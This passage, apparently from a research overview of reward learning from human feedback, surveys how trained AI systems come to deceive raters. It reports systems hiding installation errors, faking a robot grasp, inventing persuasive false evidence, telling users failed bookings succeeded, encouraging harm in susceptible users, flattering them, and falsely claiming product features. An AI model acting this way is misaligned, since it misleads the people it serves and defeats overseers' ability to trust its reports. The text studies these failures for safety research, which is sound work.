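| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A suspicious rater gets verbose logs. The user loses 0.5 because the assistant has to prove that it did the work. A trusting rater gets no NumPy at all, since the silent log already earns most of the credit for a success and an attempt might produce an error. If p is the chance of success, the switch comes at

t = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

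which is 30% here. The simulation matched this formula except at four settings, where the assistant chose verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would skip NumPy.

Here, too, the agent never chooses the policy that is truly best. A quiet installation produces the same log as skipping when it succeeds and a worse one when it fails, so skipping always looks better.

Overjustification seems much less worrying than deception. Filan said he rather liked the idea of a robot taking trouble to keep him informed, and Emmons agreed that overjustification was not really a new danger. Emmons described it as a tax on caution, and as a sign that RLHF gives an agent some incentive to correct the rater's beliefs as well as to exploit them. Overjustification can still be wasteful. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly hour with an adviser on last week's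 work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

An incentive to provide proof could help with hidden harms, if proof is possible. Suppose an agent can arrange an inspection that a country can pass only if it has no hidden killing, and that passing would convince the rater that the country is at peace. The more suspicious rater described earlier scores calm pictures at −40. Ending the killing and passing the inspection would raise the score to 10, so the agent would sacrifice up to 50 points to do both. With the more trusting rater, who scores calm pictures at 5, it would sacrifice only up to 5. If no such inspection exists, the rater's suspicion gives the agent no reason to end the killing.

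### Harms left out of the goal altogether

Harm can also grow without concealment, because preventing it takes resources that the agent could use for something it is rewarded for. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where a person values several attributes of the world but the robot's goal includes only some of them. Lang and colleagues point out that a goal could become incomplete in this way if it came from beliefs that someone formed with limited information.

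The model assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute and that resources are limited, so the robot can increase one attribute indefinitely only by reducing others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's goal rises with every attribute it includes and does not depend on the rest, and the robot eventually maximizes this goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates such problems to principal–agent models in economics, where someone designs incentives for an agent whose actions they can observe only imperfectly.

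One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the system's goal. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total value of 16. The system raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, and the total peaks at 20 when all four attributes reach 5. But the system can still increase revenue and engagement, so it continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is less than the initial 16.

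Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the robot's goal omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could reduce it a little further to improve an attribute the goal includes.

Reaching the floor need not be a disaster, as the modest loss in the example shows. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of value, however low, optimising an incomplete goal will eventually push the person's value to that level or below it if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor and any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad. Under some technical assumptions, the second condition holds when, for example, the value gained per unit of resources from increasing an attribute shrinks towards zero.

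If that condition fails, an incomplete goal can be harmless. Suppose someone values two attributes equally and one unit of either can always replace one unit of the other. A robot told to maximise only one will keep reducing the other forever, but the total will not change.

The theorem applies to a goal that ignores an attribute at every level, but a hidden harm may become visible as it grows. Killing that became widespread enough to reach the news would lower the agent's reward by 95. The theorem therefore covers a hidden harm only while it stays hidden, though an agent that can easily suppress news can keep it hidden for longer.

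Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its present level, the score on a suitable goal will rise only when the true value to the person rises. The person can also revise the goal at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that then matter most. This guarantees improvement for a while, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. But the person in this model sees the full state of the world before each revision. A rater who has seen only calm pictures would have no reason to add hidden killings to the goal.

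### A rater who knows the agent

So far the rater has judged each picture without knowing which policy produced it. The strongest objection to these results is that people learn whom to trust. Someone who knows that an agent suppresses bad news will not be impressed by its calm pictures.

The reply is correct for the perfectly informed rater mentioned earlier, as Lang and colleagues prove. Suppose that an agent facing reported killings stops 60% of them and keeps the other 40% out of the news. A rater who knows this will score its calm pictures at

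0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−90) = −30

which is exactly what the policy is worth on average, leaving aside the costs of the actions. The rater still overestimates each hidden killing by 60 and underestimates each peace by 40, but both errors average 24 over all cases, so they cancel. The calm pictures of an agent that always stopped the killing would score 10, and those of an agent that always suppressed the news would score −90. The apparent return of every policy equals its true return, and the agent can no longer gain from appearances.

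To score policies this way, the rater would need to know how likely each starting situation is, how the world responds to every action, and what evidence each state produces. They would also need to know what the agent does in every situation, including those nobody sees, and to combine all this without error.

A rater needs more than accurate beliefs about agents in general. Emmons gave Filan the example of a robot that works in a room without a camera. The rater may know exactly what robots tend to do in such rooms, but that knowledge stays the same whatever this robot does, so the ratings give the robot no reason to work well there.

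The informed rater's scores also have to change with the policy. The rater gives the same calm picture 10 when it comes from one agent and −90 when it comes from another, but a reward model based only on outcomes must give it a single score. As training changes the agent, old comparisons go out of date, and only raters who understand the new policy could replace them. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, raters keep supplying new comparisons during training, but they judge short clips and nobody tells them what the agent would do elsewhere.

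Filan noticed that this is circular, because the rater's beliefs about the agent help to shape the agent. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, a rater whose suspicion is below 83% trains the assistant to hide every failure. A log showing only the driver then always means that a failure was hidden, so the rater should have been certain of it. A rater whose suspicion is above 83% trains the assistant to report errors, after which such logs no longer appear and nothing contradicts the suspicion. This is the right behaviour, but to maintain it the rater must stay suspicious of an assistant that has never hidden anything. If the rater's suspicion fell below 83% because of this honest record, further training would teach the assistant to hide errors.

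Emmons described this as "strategically choosing" the rater's beliefs, for their effect on the agent and not for their accuracy. The strategy has limits. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, no level of suspicion leads the assistant to stop after the driver, and no level of trust leads it to install NumPy quietly. (These failures assume a program that takes the ratings at face value.)

Lang and colleagues show with a small example that training can fail even if raters abandon the choice formula and give whatever answers would train the best agent. In terms of the killing story, the agent can do nothing, which leaves a reported killing; reliably suppress the news; or make a peace effort, which usually works but occasionally fails on camera. Suppose all three cost the same. If the raters favour calm pictures over mass graves, the agent will suppress the news, because that produces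 calm pictures every time. If they favour mass graves, it will do nothing. If they favour neither, it will be indifferent between all three. No ranking of the pictures makes it prefer the peace effort.

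## Measured cases in robots and language models

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an early case from training simulated robots on the clip comparisons described earlier. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but instead it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat picture that did not show the distance between the hand and the object, so this looked much the same as a real grasp, and it was presumably easier to learn.

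OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene the raters saw, which helped them judge depth. This worked because someone had noticed the trick and knew what evidence would expose it. The post describes a single example without any measurements, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Later experiments compared people's judgements with a known right answer, so researchers could count the mistakes.

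### Wrong answers under a time limit

The best-known of these is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who gave language models two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelancing website Upwork, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

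The evaluators had access to all the information they needed but little time to examine it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers could tell when an evaluator was wrong because people without a time limit had already determined the correct answers about the passages, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for the passages, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

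| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators became less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier.

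Wen and colleagues also looked at what had fooled people. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In one case it produced false statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on a few tests of their own, which the code passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

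As a check, the researchers trained models by rewarding correctness directly. These models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

A later examination of the code casts doubt on part of the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models had scored answers about the passages without access to the passages. The model in training had received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. When they asked GPT-4o, a more capable model, whether these openings contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no in about 88% of cases. The model in training therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't reward it for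 being right. In their own runs, trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, the one with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the whole passage, which required a newer language model that could take longer inputs. They also rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% after the original training.

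The critics also tried the new model and instructions with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original pattern. They did not establish whether the model or the instructions caused the change.

Wen's team replied that they withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to represent a rater with no time to check a long source, and that cutting inputs short is common practice. The critics answered that the paper mentions neither choice. They added that the judges in the earlier study that inspired the design had help, including a tool that checked quotations.

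The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and their findings do not change its central observation that people approved more of the wrong answers after training. But it is now doubtful whether an ordinary training process would produce such answers. The experiment on passages better supports the narrower claim that training can make false answers more persuasive when the reward does not depend on whether they are true. The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

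### Failed bookings and susceptible users

Besides paying raters, companies collect free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a language model trains on this kind of feedback. (Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen's study.) Other language models simulated the users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more simulated users.

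One of their settings resembles the hidden error message in the CUDA example. A user asks an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error. The user cannot see the tool and tends to give bad feedback when told about the error. The assistant began as a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely acceptably. After a few rounds, it was telling users that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk them out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

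In another setting, users told a chatbot that acted as a therapist about a temptation, such as using drugs. Some of them rewarded it for encouraging them. Here the user can read every word of the reply, and what the rating leaves out is the later damage. (Whether it helps to collect ratings after the consequences are known is a question for the next section.)

Real users are unlikely to all reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. The other users rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

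Such a small minority can have this effect because the chatbot can tell users apart. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would please one user in 50 and displease the rest. But the chatbot received background information about each user that contained clues, so it could score well with both groups. The clues were strong in the main experiment because the researchers gave susceptible users traits suggesting gullibility or over-dependence on the therapist. They report that the result did not depend on these particular clues. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, since a model usually has no information about which rater will judge its answer.

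The targeting also makes the harm hard to find. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. To find the harm, a tester would have had to pose as a susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy setting, the filter removed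 most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The study's obvious weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that told the simulated users how to react. In one setting, users try something harmful and then rate the conversation more highly because they enjoyed it, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give the kind of feedback they simulated. In support, they cite Wen's study with real people, which Carroll later doubted. The case that followed in 2025 involved real users but was not an experiment.

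### A chatbot update that users rated well

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and restored an earlier version.

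*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes why OpenAI released the update. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they had been asked to focus on tone and style and had not been told to look for flattery. OpenAI's other evaluations did not catch the problem either. The company went ahead because users rated the new version well in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one.

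OpenAI traced the change to a reward it had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of its other reward models. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It described the resulting replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

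The ratings showed that people liked the replies when they read them, but not whether the support was sincere or what would come of it when someone was angry or about to do something rash. A thumbs up is the same label whether the reply gave good advice or reckless encouragement.

This failure differs from the robot hand's because users could see the flattery. As a group they gave the update good ratings, but within days of its release enough of them objected that OpenAI withdrew it. Presumably many people didn't mind being praised in a single reply and noticed a pattern only after several, or after reading other people's examples.

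The account comes from the company itself and does not isolate the cause. Doing so would require training two otherwise identical versions, one with the thumbs-up reward and one without. The account also does not measure how many people were harmed.

### When the learner has less information than the rater

In all these cases the judgements were faulty or incomplete. Training can also go wrong when the judgements are accurate but the reward model lacks the information they were based on.

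In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot arm that feeds a patient with a spoon. A program generated the preference comparisons from the true reward, which includes whether the food reaches the patient's mouth. In one version of the experiment, neither the reward model nor the robot received any information about the food.

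| Source of the robot's reward | Information about the food | Successful feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | Yes | 97.3% |
| Learned from comparisons | No | 4.0% |
| True reward | No | 99.0% |

The last row shows that a robot can feed someone without tracking the food, provided that its rewards during training depend on what really happens to the food. The robot's inability to track the food therefore doesn't explain the 4% by itself. Without information about the food, the reward model relied mainly on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. It also gave weight to a joint angle and to two components of the arm's motion that had no bearing on the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

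Complete information does not guarantee success either. In another set-up of the same task, the reward model had all the information it needed and predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but the robot succeeded only 60.3% of the time. Nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned that further back is better, which is true only until the spoon reaches the mouth, so the robot tried to move the spoon behind the patient's head. The reward model scored this behaviour at 277, although its true value was −27. It scored the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward at 124, close to the true value of 129. As in Wu's experiment with reversed labels, accuracy on new comparisons did little to reveal the problem.

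The feeding failure is easier to repair than a hidden harm because the comparisons already reflect what happened to the food, whereas those in the killing example contained no trace of the harm. Giving the reward model a sensor reading that shows the food may therefore be enough to repair the feeding failure.

Sometimes, though, the missing information is not available to the learner in any form. It then has to infer it, which is the problem that Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse mathematically. Their learner keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world and takes account of everything observed so far. The expected reward for an action a is

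reward(b, a) = Σ b(s) × r(s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible states s, and r(s, a) is the true reward for taking action a in state s. This resembles the formula for the score of an observation, but b is now the learner's belief and not the rater's.

A learner that keeps track of the past can distinguish situations that look identical in the present. Suppose that bringing a full spoon to the mouth has a reward of 10 and bringing an empty one has a reward of −10. If the arm has moved smoothly, the learner might estimate a 90% chance that the food is still there, which gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the arm jolted on the way, the estimate might fall to 20%, which gives −6. A reward model that used only the spoon's final position would have to give both cases the same score.

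The learner also needs a model of how the world changes and how states produce observations. It has to estimate this model from data, and mistakes in it lead to mistaken beliefs, which can build up as the learner updates them at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a limit on this. After t steps, the average error in the belief is at most

c × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α)

where c grows with the errors in the learned model, and

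α = (1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ)

has to be less than 1. Both κ_P and κ_Φ lie between 0 and 1. The first measures how far the world forgets: it is high if any two states are likely to lead to the same next states. The second is high if different states tend to produce the same observations. With κ_P at 0.8 and κ_Φ at 0.5, α is 0.5, and the error never exceeds 2c. With both at 0.5, α is 1.25, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

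This condition is hard to meet when harms are lasting, such as spilled food. If a full spoon has a 5% chance of spilling at each step, κ_P can be at most 0.05, and α is below 1 only if κ_Φ is above about 0.98, which means that observations give almost no information about the food. Uninformative observations help because the theorem compares the learner's belief with that of an ideal reasoner who has the same evidence, and if that evidence is poor, both are equally ignorant. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner might do well without meeting it.

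Zolnouri and Cayci then bound the resulting error in the learned reward. The bound has three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and disappears as that number grows. The second comes from the learner's faulty model of the world. More comparisons do not remove it, so collecting more preferences is no substitute for understanding the situation in which people gave them. The third is a bias from a technique that stabilises the calculation. The theory assumes that the number of states is finite and that the true model is among those the learner considers. Zolnouri and Cayci leave the training of an agent to later work.

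### Whether stronger systems would do the same

Apart from GPT-4o, the systems in these cases were simulated robots or fairly small language models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues worry that more capable systems will be better at misleading people, and Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective.

There is little direct evidence on this point. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase after training in several models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, but this does not show that it grows with model size. They also tried training for conversations of up to ten steps, reasoning that an agent that plans further ahead has more opportunity to manipulate. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attributed to unstable training.

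The repeat of Wen's experiment, with a newer model and the full passages, is some evidence in the other direction. Training produced more correct answers because giving the right answer had become a practical way to earn reward. Greater ability can help an agent do a task properly as well as fake it. In the booking experiment, greater ability would not have helped the assistant do the task properly, because the tool always failed and an honest reply was likely to get bad feedback. Lang and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of case.

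A stronger agent might therefore be less likely to cheat at tasks it can now do well. But if preventing a harm still takes a lot of effort and hiding it becomes easy, the same gain in ability would make the problem worse. None of these experiments tests the second possibility in a highly capable system.

These cases also include only harms that someone could detect, a limitation that is hard to avoid. The researchers could count the wrong answers because they had an answer key, and they knew about the failed bookings and the spilled food because they had built the simulations. With GPT-4o, users complained. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often training on people's preferences produces harms that leave no such record.

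## Whether showing the rater more evidence settles what they value

In the three-world example, the calm pictures fitted both peace and hidden killing. Suppose the AI can now add a satellite image that clearly shows the graves in a country with a hidden killing. The rater scores this image at −90.

Let P be the value of peace and H the value of hidden killing. Without the image, the program knows that calm pictures score 5. If it also knows the rater's belief model, which here means the 95% and 5% they give to the two possibilities, it can write

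0.95 × P + 0.05 × H = 5

One equation cannot fix two unknowns. The true values of 10 and −90 satisfy it, but so do 5 and 5, and so do 0 for peace and 100 for hidden killing. The satellite image supplies H = −90, which gives

P = (5 + 4.5) / 0.95 = 10

The third value, −90 for reported killing, comes from the news pictures. Comparisons determine only the differences between values, so the same constant could be added to all three. An agent with these values would stop a reported killing instead of suppressing the news.

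One revealing case can therefore determine the value of a harm that usually stays hidden. Peace comes out well ahead of hidden killing even if the program is somewhat wrong about the rater's beliefs. If the program assumes the rater suspects a hidden killing with probability h, it calculates the gap between the two as 95 / (1 − h), which is 95 with no suspicion, 100 at 5% and 190 at 50%.

### A reward that fits everything the rater sees

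The calculation assumes that the killing shown in the satellite image is as bad as one hidden behind calm pictures, so the image changes what the rater knows but not how bad the killing is. The ratings do not support this assumption, even though it may seem obvious.

Suppose a program drops the assumption and defines an outcome's value as how good the evidence looks to the rater. That value is again the apparent return, and it fits every choice the rater could make, however much evidence the AI adds.

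The ratings still fit a reward based on appearances when we allow for the rater's uncertainty, as long as the rater considers only outcomes that could have produced the evidence. Those outcomes all have the same apparent return, so averaging over them changes nothing. For the calm pictures, the average is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 5, which is the score the rater gave. An agent trained on this reward could gain 95 by ending the killing shown in the satellite image, but it could gain as much by disabling the satellite.

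This reward differs from the lesson that the AI draws in Wentworth's story, that unreported killings are acceptable. A rater can refute that lesson by ranking a massacre low when the AI describes it and says that no journalist covered it. The table compares the scores that three hypotheses predict.

| What the rater sees | Rater's score | All killings are bad | Only reported killings are bad | Whatever looks good is good |
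|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm pictures | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mass graves on the news | −90 | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| Satellite image of an unreported killing | −90 | −90 | 5 | −90 |
| Description of an unreported killing | −90 | −90 | 5 | −90 |

The satellite image and the description both rule out the hypothesis that only reported killings are bad. The other two hypotheses agree on every row. They differ over a killing the rater never sees or reads about, which is worth −90 under one and 5 under the other, and there is no rating for that case.

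The rater might protest that they would mind such a killing even if they never found out. A human listener would take this as a remark about the killing, but a program that only fits scores can treat it as one more description that looks bad to the rater and fit them just as well.

Evidence can therefore exclude any hypothesis that predicts the wrong score for something the rater can see or read. Choosing between hypotheses that differ only about what nobody shows the rater takes an assumption, such as that a fact counts the same whether or not the rater learns of it. The example of the forged letter about a missing friend is a good reason to believe this of most people, but it is an argument about desires and does not come from the ratings. (Lang and colleagues describe the limit in general terms through the ambiguity, the set of changes to the returns that would leave every judgement the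 same. The same rival also appears when developers train an AI to report what it knows, as the next section explains.)

Mistakes by the rater make the choice harder. Suppose thin cloud covers some satellite images, and the rater mistakes the graves for ploughed fields and scores the images at 5. The hypothesis that all killings are bad predicts −90 for these images, unless someone adds an account of the rater's mistake. The hypothesis that whatever looks good is good predicts 5 without one. If nobody models the mistakes, more comparisons will count against the right hypothesis.

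### The selection problem

The satellite image was useful because someone had pointed the camera at the right place. Wentworth remarks in *The Pointers Problem* that he probably wouldn't notice the genocide unless the AI already treated it as important enough to point out to him. The selection problem is that the AI needs ratings to learn what matters, but it can show the rater only a tiny part of each world, and choosing that part well requires already knowing what matters.

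It could choose at random. Suppose 10,000 images cover a country, one of them shows graves, and the rater looks at 20. The chance of seeing the graves is 0.2%. Over 500 countries that each have a hidden killing, the chance of seeing graves at least once rises to about 63%, and one revealing case may be enough. But if only one country in 20 has a hidden killing, reaching the same chance would require 200,000 images from 10,000 countries, to learn about one kind of harm. Random images also reveal only harms that are visible in a single image, so they would miss a killing that could be detected only by comparing two censuses.

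The rater must then notice what the image shows. Xing proves a minimum number of labels that applies even if the program uses all the earlier answers to choose each comparison. Suppose the program must identify the right one of 1,000 candidate sets of values, with at most a 10% chance of error, and no two options differ in value by more than 2. If the rater's attention is 0.05, as in the earlier examples, the program needs at least about 1,100 labels. Choosing comparisons well helps if it finds pairs in which raters notice the difference, but it cannot make up for their failure to notice.

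### Ranking actions

Having people rank the AI's possible actions avoids having to choose snapshots. It works well if the rater knows about the killing and the list describes the actions frankly, because few people would rank "keep the killing out of the news" above "stop the killing".

Suppose the killing is hidden, and the AI, which knows about it, offers to send a peace mission. The mission would certainly bring peace, at a penalty of 20, so it is worth 10 − 20 = −10. The rater thinks there is only a 5% chance of a killing, so they value doing nothing at 5 and reject the mission. Because there is a killing, doing nothing is actually worth −90. The rater would choose the mission only if they thought the chance of a killing was above 20%. The AI could correct the ranking by mentioning the killing, but it would first have to know that the killing was worth mentioning, which is the selection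 problem again.

Wentworth also points out that it is hard to say what makes a rater's forecast accurate enough. We usually test someone's picture of the world by how well it predicts what they will observe, but a person could predict the news perfectly and still know nothing about the deaths it doesn't report.

### Judging invented cases

The AI could make up a revealing case instead of waiting for one to occur. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate the advantage with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading towards some people and the conductor could divert it to another track. If the other track is empty, someone who wants as few deaths as possible and someone who refuses to cause a death by diverting the train will both divert it. If the other track has more people on it, both will leave the train alone.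 A rater's choice reveals which view they hold only in the unusual case where the other track has some people on it, but fewer than the first.

Their method, called ReQueST, first learns how an environment works from recordings of an agent's behaviour, without any human ratings. It then uses this to generate imaginary sequences of events. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. This process repeats until the user is satisfied, after which an agent uses the predicted rewards to plan its actions.

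Four criteria guide the choice of sequences, and none of them requires knowing in advance what the user cares about. The program looks for sequences

- on which the networks disagree most;
- with the highest predicted reward, since an agent would exploit any mistakes there;
- with the lowest predicted reward, to check that the program has understood what is unsafe;
- that are least like anything the user has already labelled.

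In one test, Reddy and colleagues had an agent try to reach a goal in one corner of a map and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started in the goal's corner and seldom went near the trap, but it was then tested from the trap's corner. They compared ReQueST with two methods that could collect ratings only for places the agent had visited. Those methods did not learn to recognise a single unsafe position, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST collected ratings for imaginary positions all over the map, learned to recognise every unsafe one, and produced an agent that never entered the trap. The program also learned about the map from random imaginary cases, but more slowly than from chosen ones. In a car-racing video game, the random cases gave clearly worse results.

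These results came from simulated users who applied the true reward to every case. Anyone who knew the rules could tell whether a position on the map was safe, so no harm was hidden from the user. If the program generated an imaginary country with a hidden killing and displayed it as calm pictures, a real user would label it good, whichever criterion the program had used to select it. The networks would then all learn to rate it as good.

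The program must also be able to generate examples of the harm. In a test on handwritten digits, the rating methods trained on 5 to 9 and then had to recognise 0 to 4. ReQueST could show the rater 0 to 4 because its image generator had already trained on all ten digits. For more serious harms, the recordings might have to include past disasters, which Reddy and colleagues suggest as a possible source.

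There is a trade-off between informative cases and realistic ones. In the map test, imaginary positions that the agent could not have reached from its starting point were essential, but in the racing game the program did best with sequences that could really happen. Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unrealistic images hard to interpret.

### Independent sources

If one source of evidence may be misleading, a natural remedy is to consult several. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, work out when this succeeds. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward, which may be wrong. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high observed reward even though it lost every race.

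Their first result is that an agent can learn nothing about the true reward if any pattern of errors is possible. For any world, we can construct a second by replacing each true reward r with 1 − r and changing the errors so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, but a policy's total true rewards in them over t steps always add up to t, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

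Limiting the number of errors does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two misleading states, many good ones, and an agent that can move to any state. The agent knows that observed rewards may be wrong and tries to maximise the true reward. It can still settle permanently in a misleading state and lose up to 1 − 1/n of a possible reward of 1 at every step, where n is the number of states that might mislead it (a loss of 0.9 with ten such states). The agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so it cannot check whether a state is as good as it looks.

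It helps if the agent can learn about a state from somewhere else, such as stories or a supervisor's occasional careful evaluation. Suppose at most q viewpoints give false reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if each state is visible either from a viewpoint known to be safe or from more than 2q viewpoints. With q = 2, five viewpoints are enough, because at least three will give true reports, which is a majority.

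This suggests asking five sources about a distant country, perhaps a news agency, an aid organisation, a satellite company, a group of refugees and the national statistics office. But when a killing is well hidden, four of the five may have seen nothing unusual. The theorem allows a viewpoint to give no answer, which does not count as a false one. But a source that reports peace because it has seen no killing has given a false answer, and four false answers out of five break the theorem's condition. The agent would then follow the majority and wrongly conclude that the country is at peace.

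The theorem also assumes that errors depend on where the observer is, not on what they are looking at. Everitt and colleagues find this plausible for faulty sensors, but think that mistaken human evaluations probably need different assumptions. A killing that its perpetrators conceal from everyone does not fit the assumption, because it is hard to see from every position, and extra viewpoints may only add support for the wrong answer. One source that is known to find killings where they occur, such as an inspector with free access, would be more useful.

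### Judging after the outcome

Some harms are hidden only because the rater answers too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise people choosing a product from an online shop, a restaurant or an online course. In the shop, a customer who needed 8K resolution might choose among three televisions. The chatbot had a table listing each television's price and eight features, with some entries left unspecified. The customer could not see the features, so they had to ask the chatbot about them before buying one television or none.

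A large language model played the customers and made 11,000 comparisons between two conversations for each of the three tasks. With immediate feedback, it compared the service before it was told how the purchases turned out. With partial hindsight, it was first told whether the chosen product met the customer's requirement. With full hindsight, it had all the information about the outcome.

The researchers also calculated a true utility for every conversation. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product without the required feature was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible result was 1.

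Training on immediate feedback taught one small model, Llama-2-7B, to satisfy customers while misleading them. It learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average true utility fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern. Direct preference optimisation also produced a misleading chatbot with immediate feedback (true utility −0.51) and a better one with partial hindsight (0.18).

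Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Chatbot trained with | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regretted the decision |
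|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

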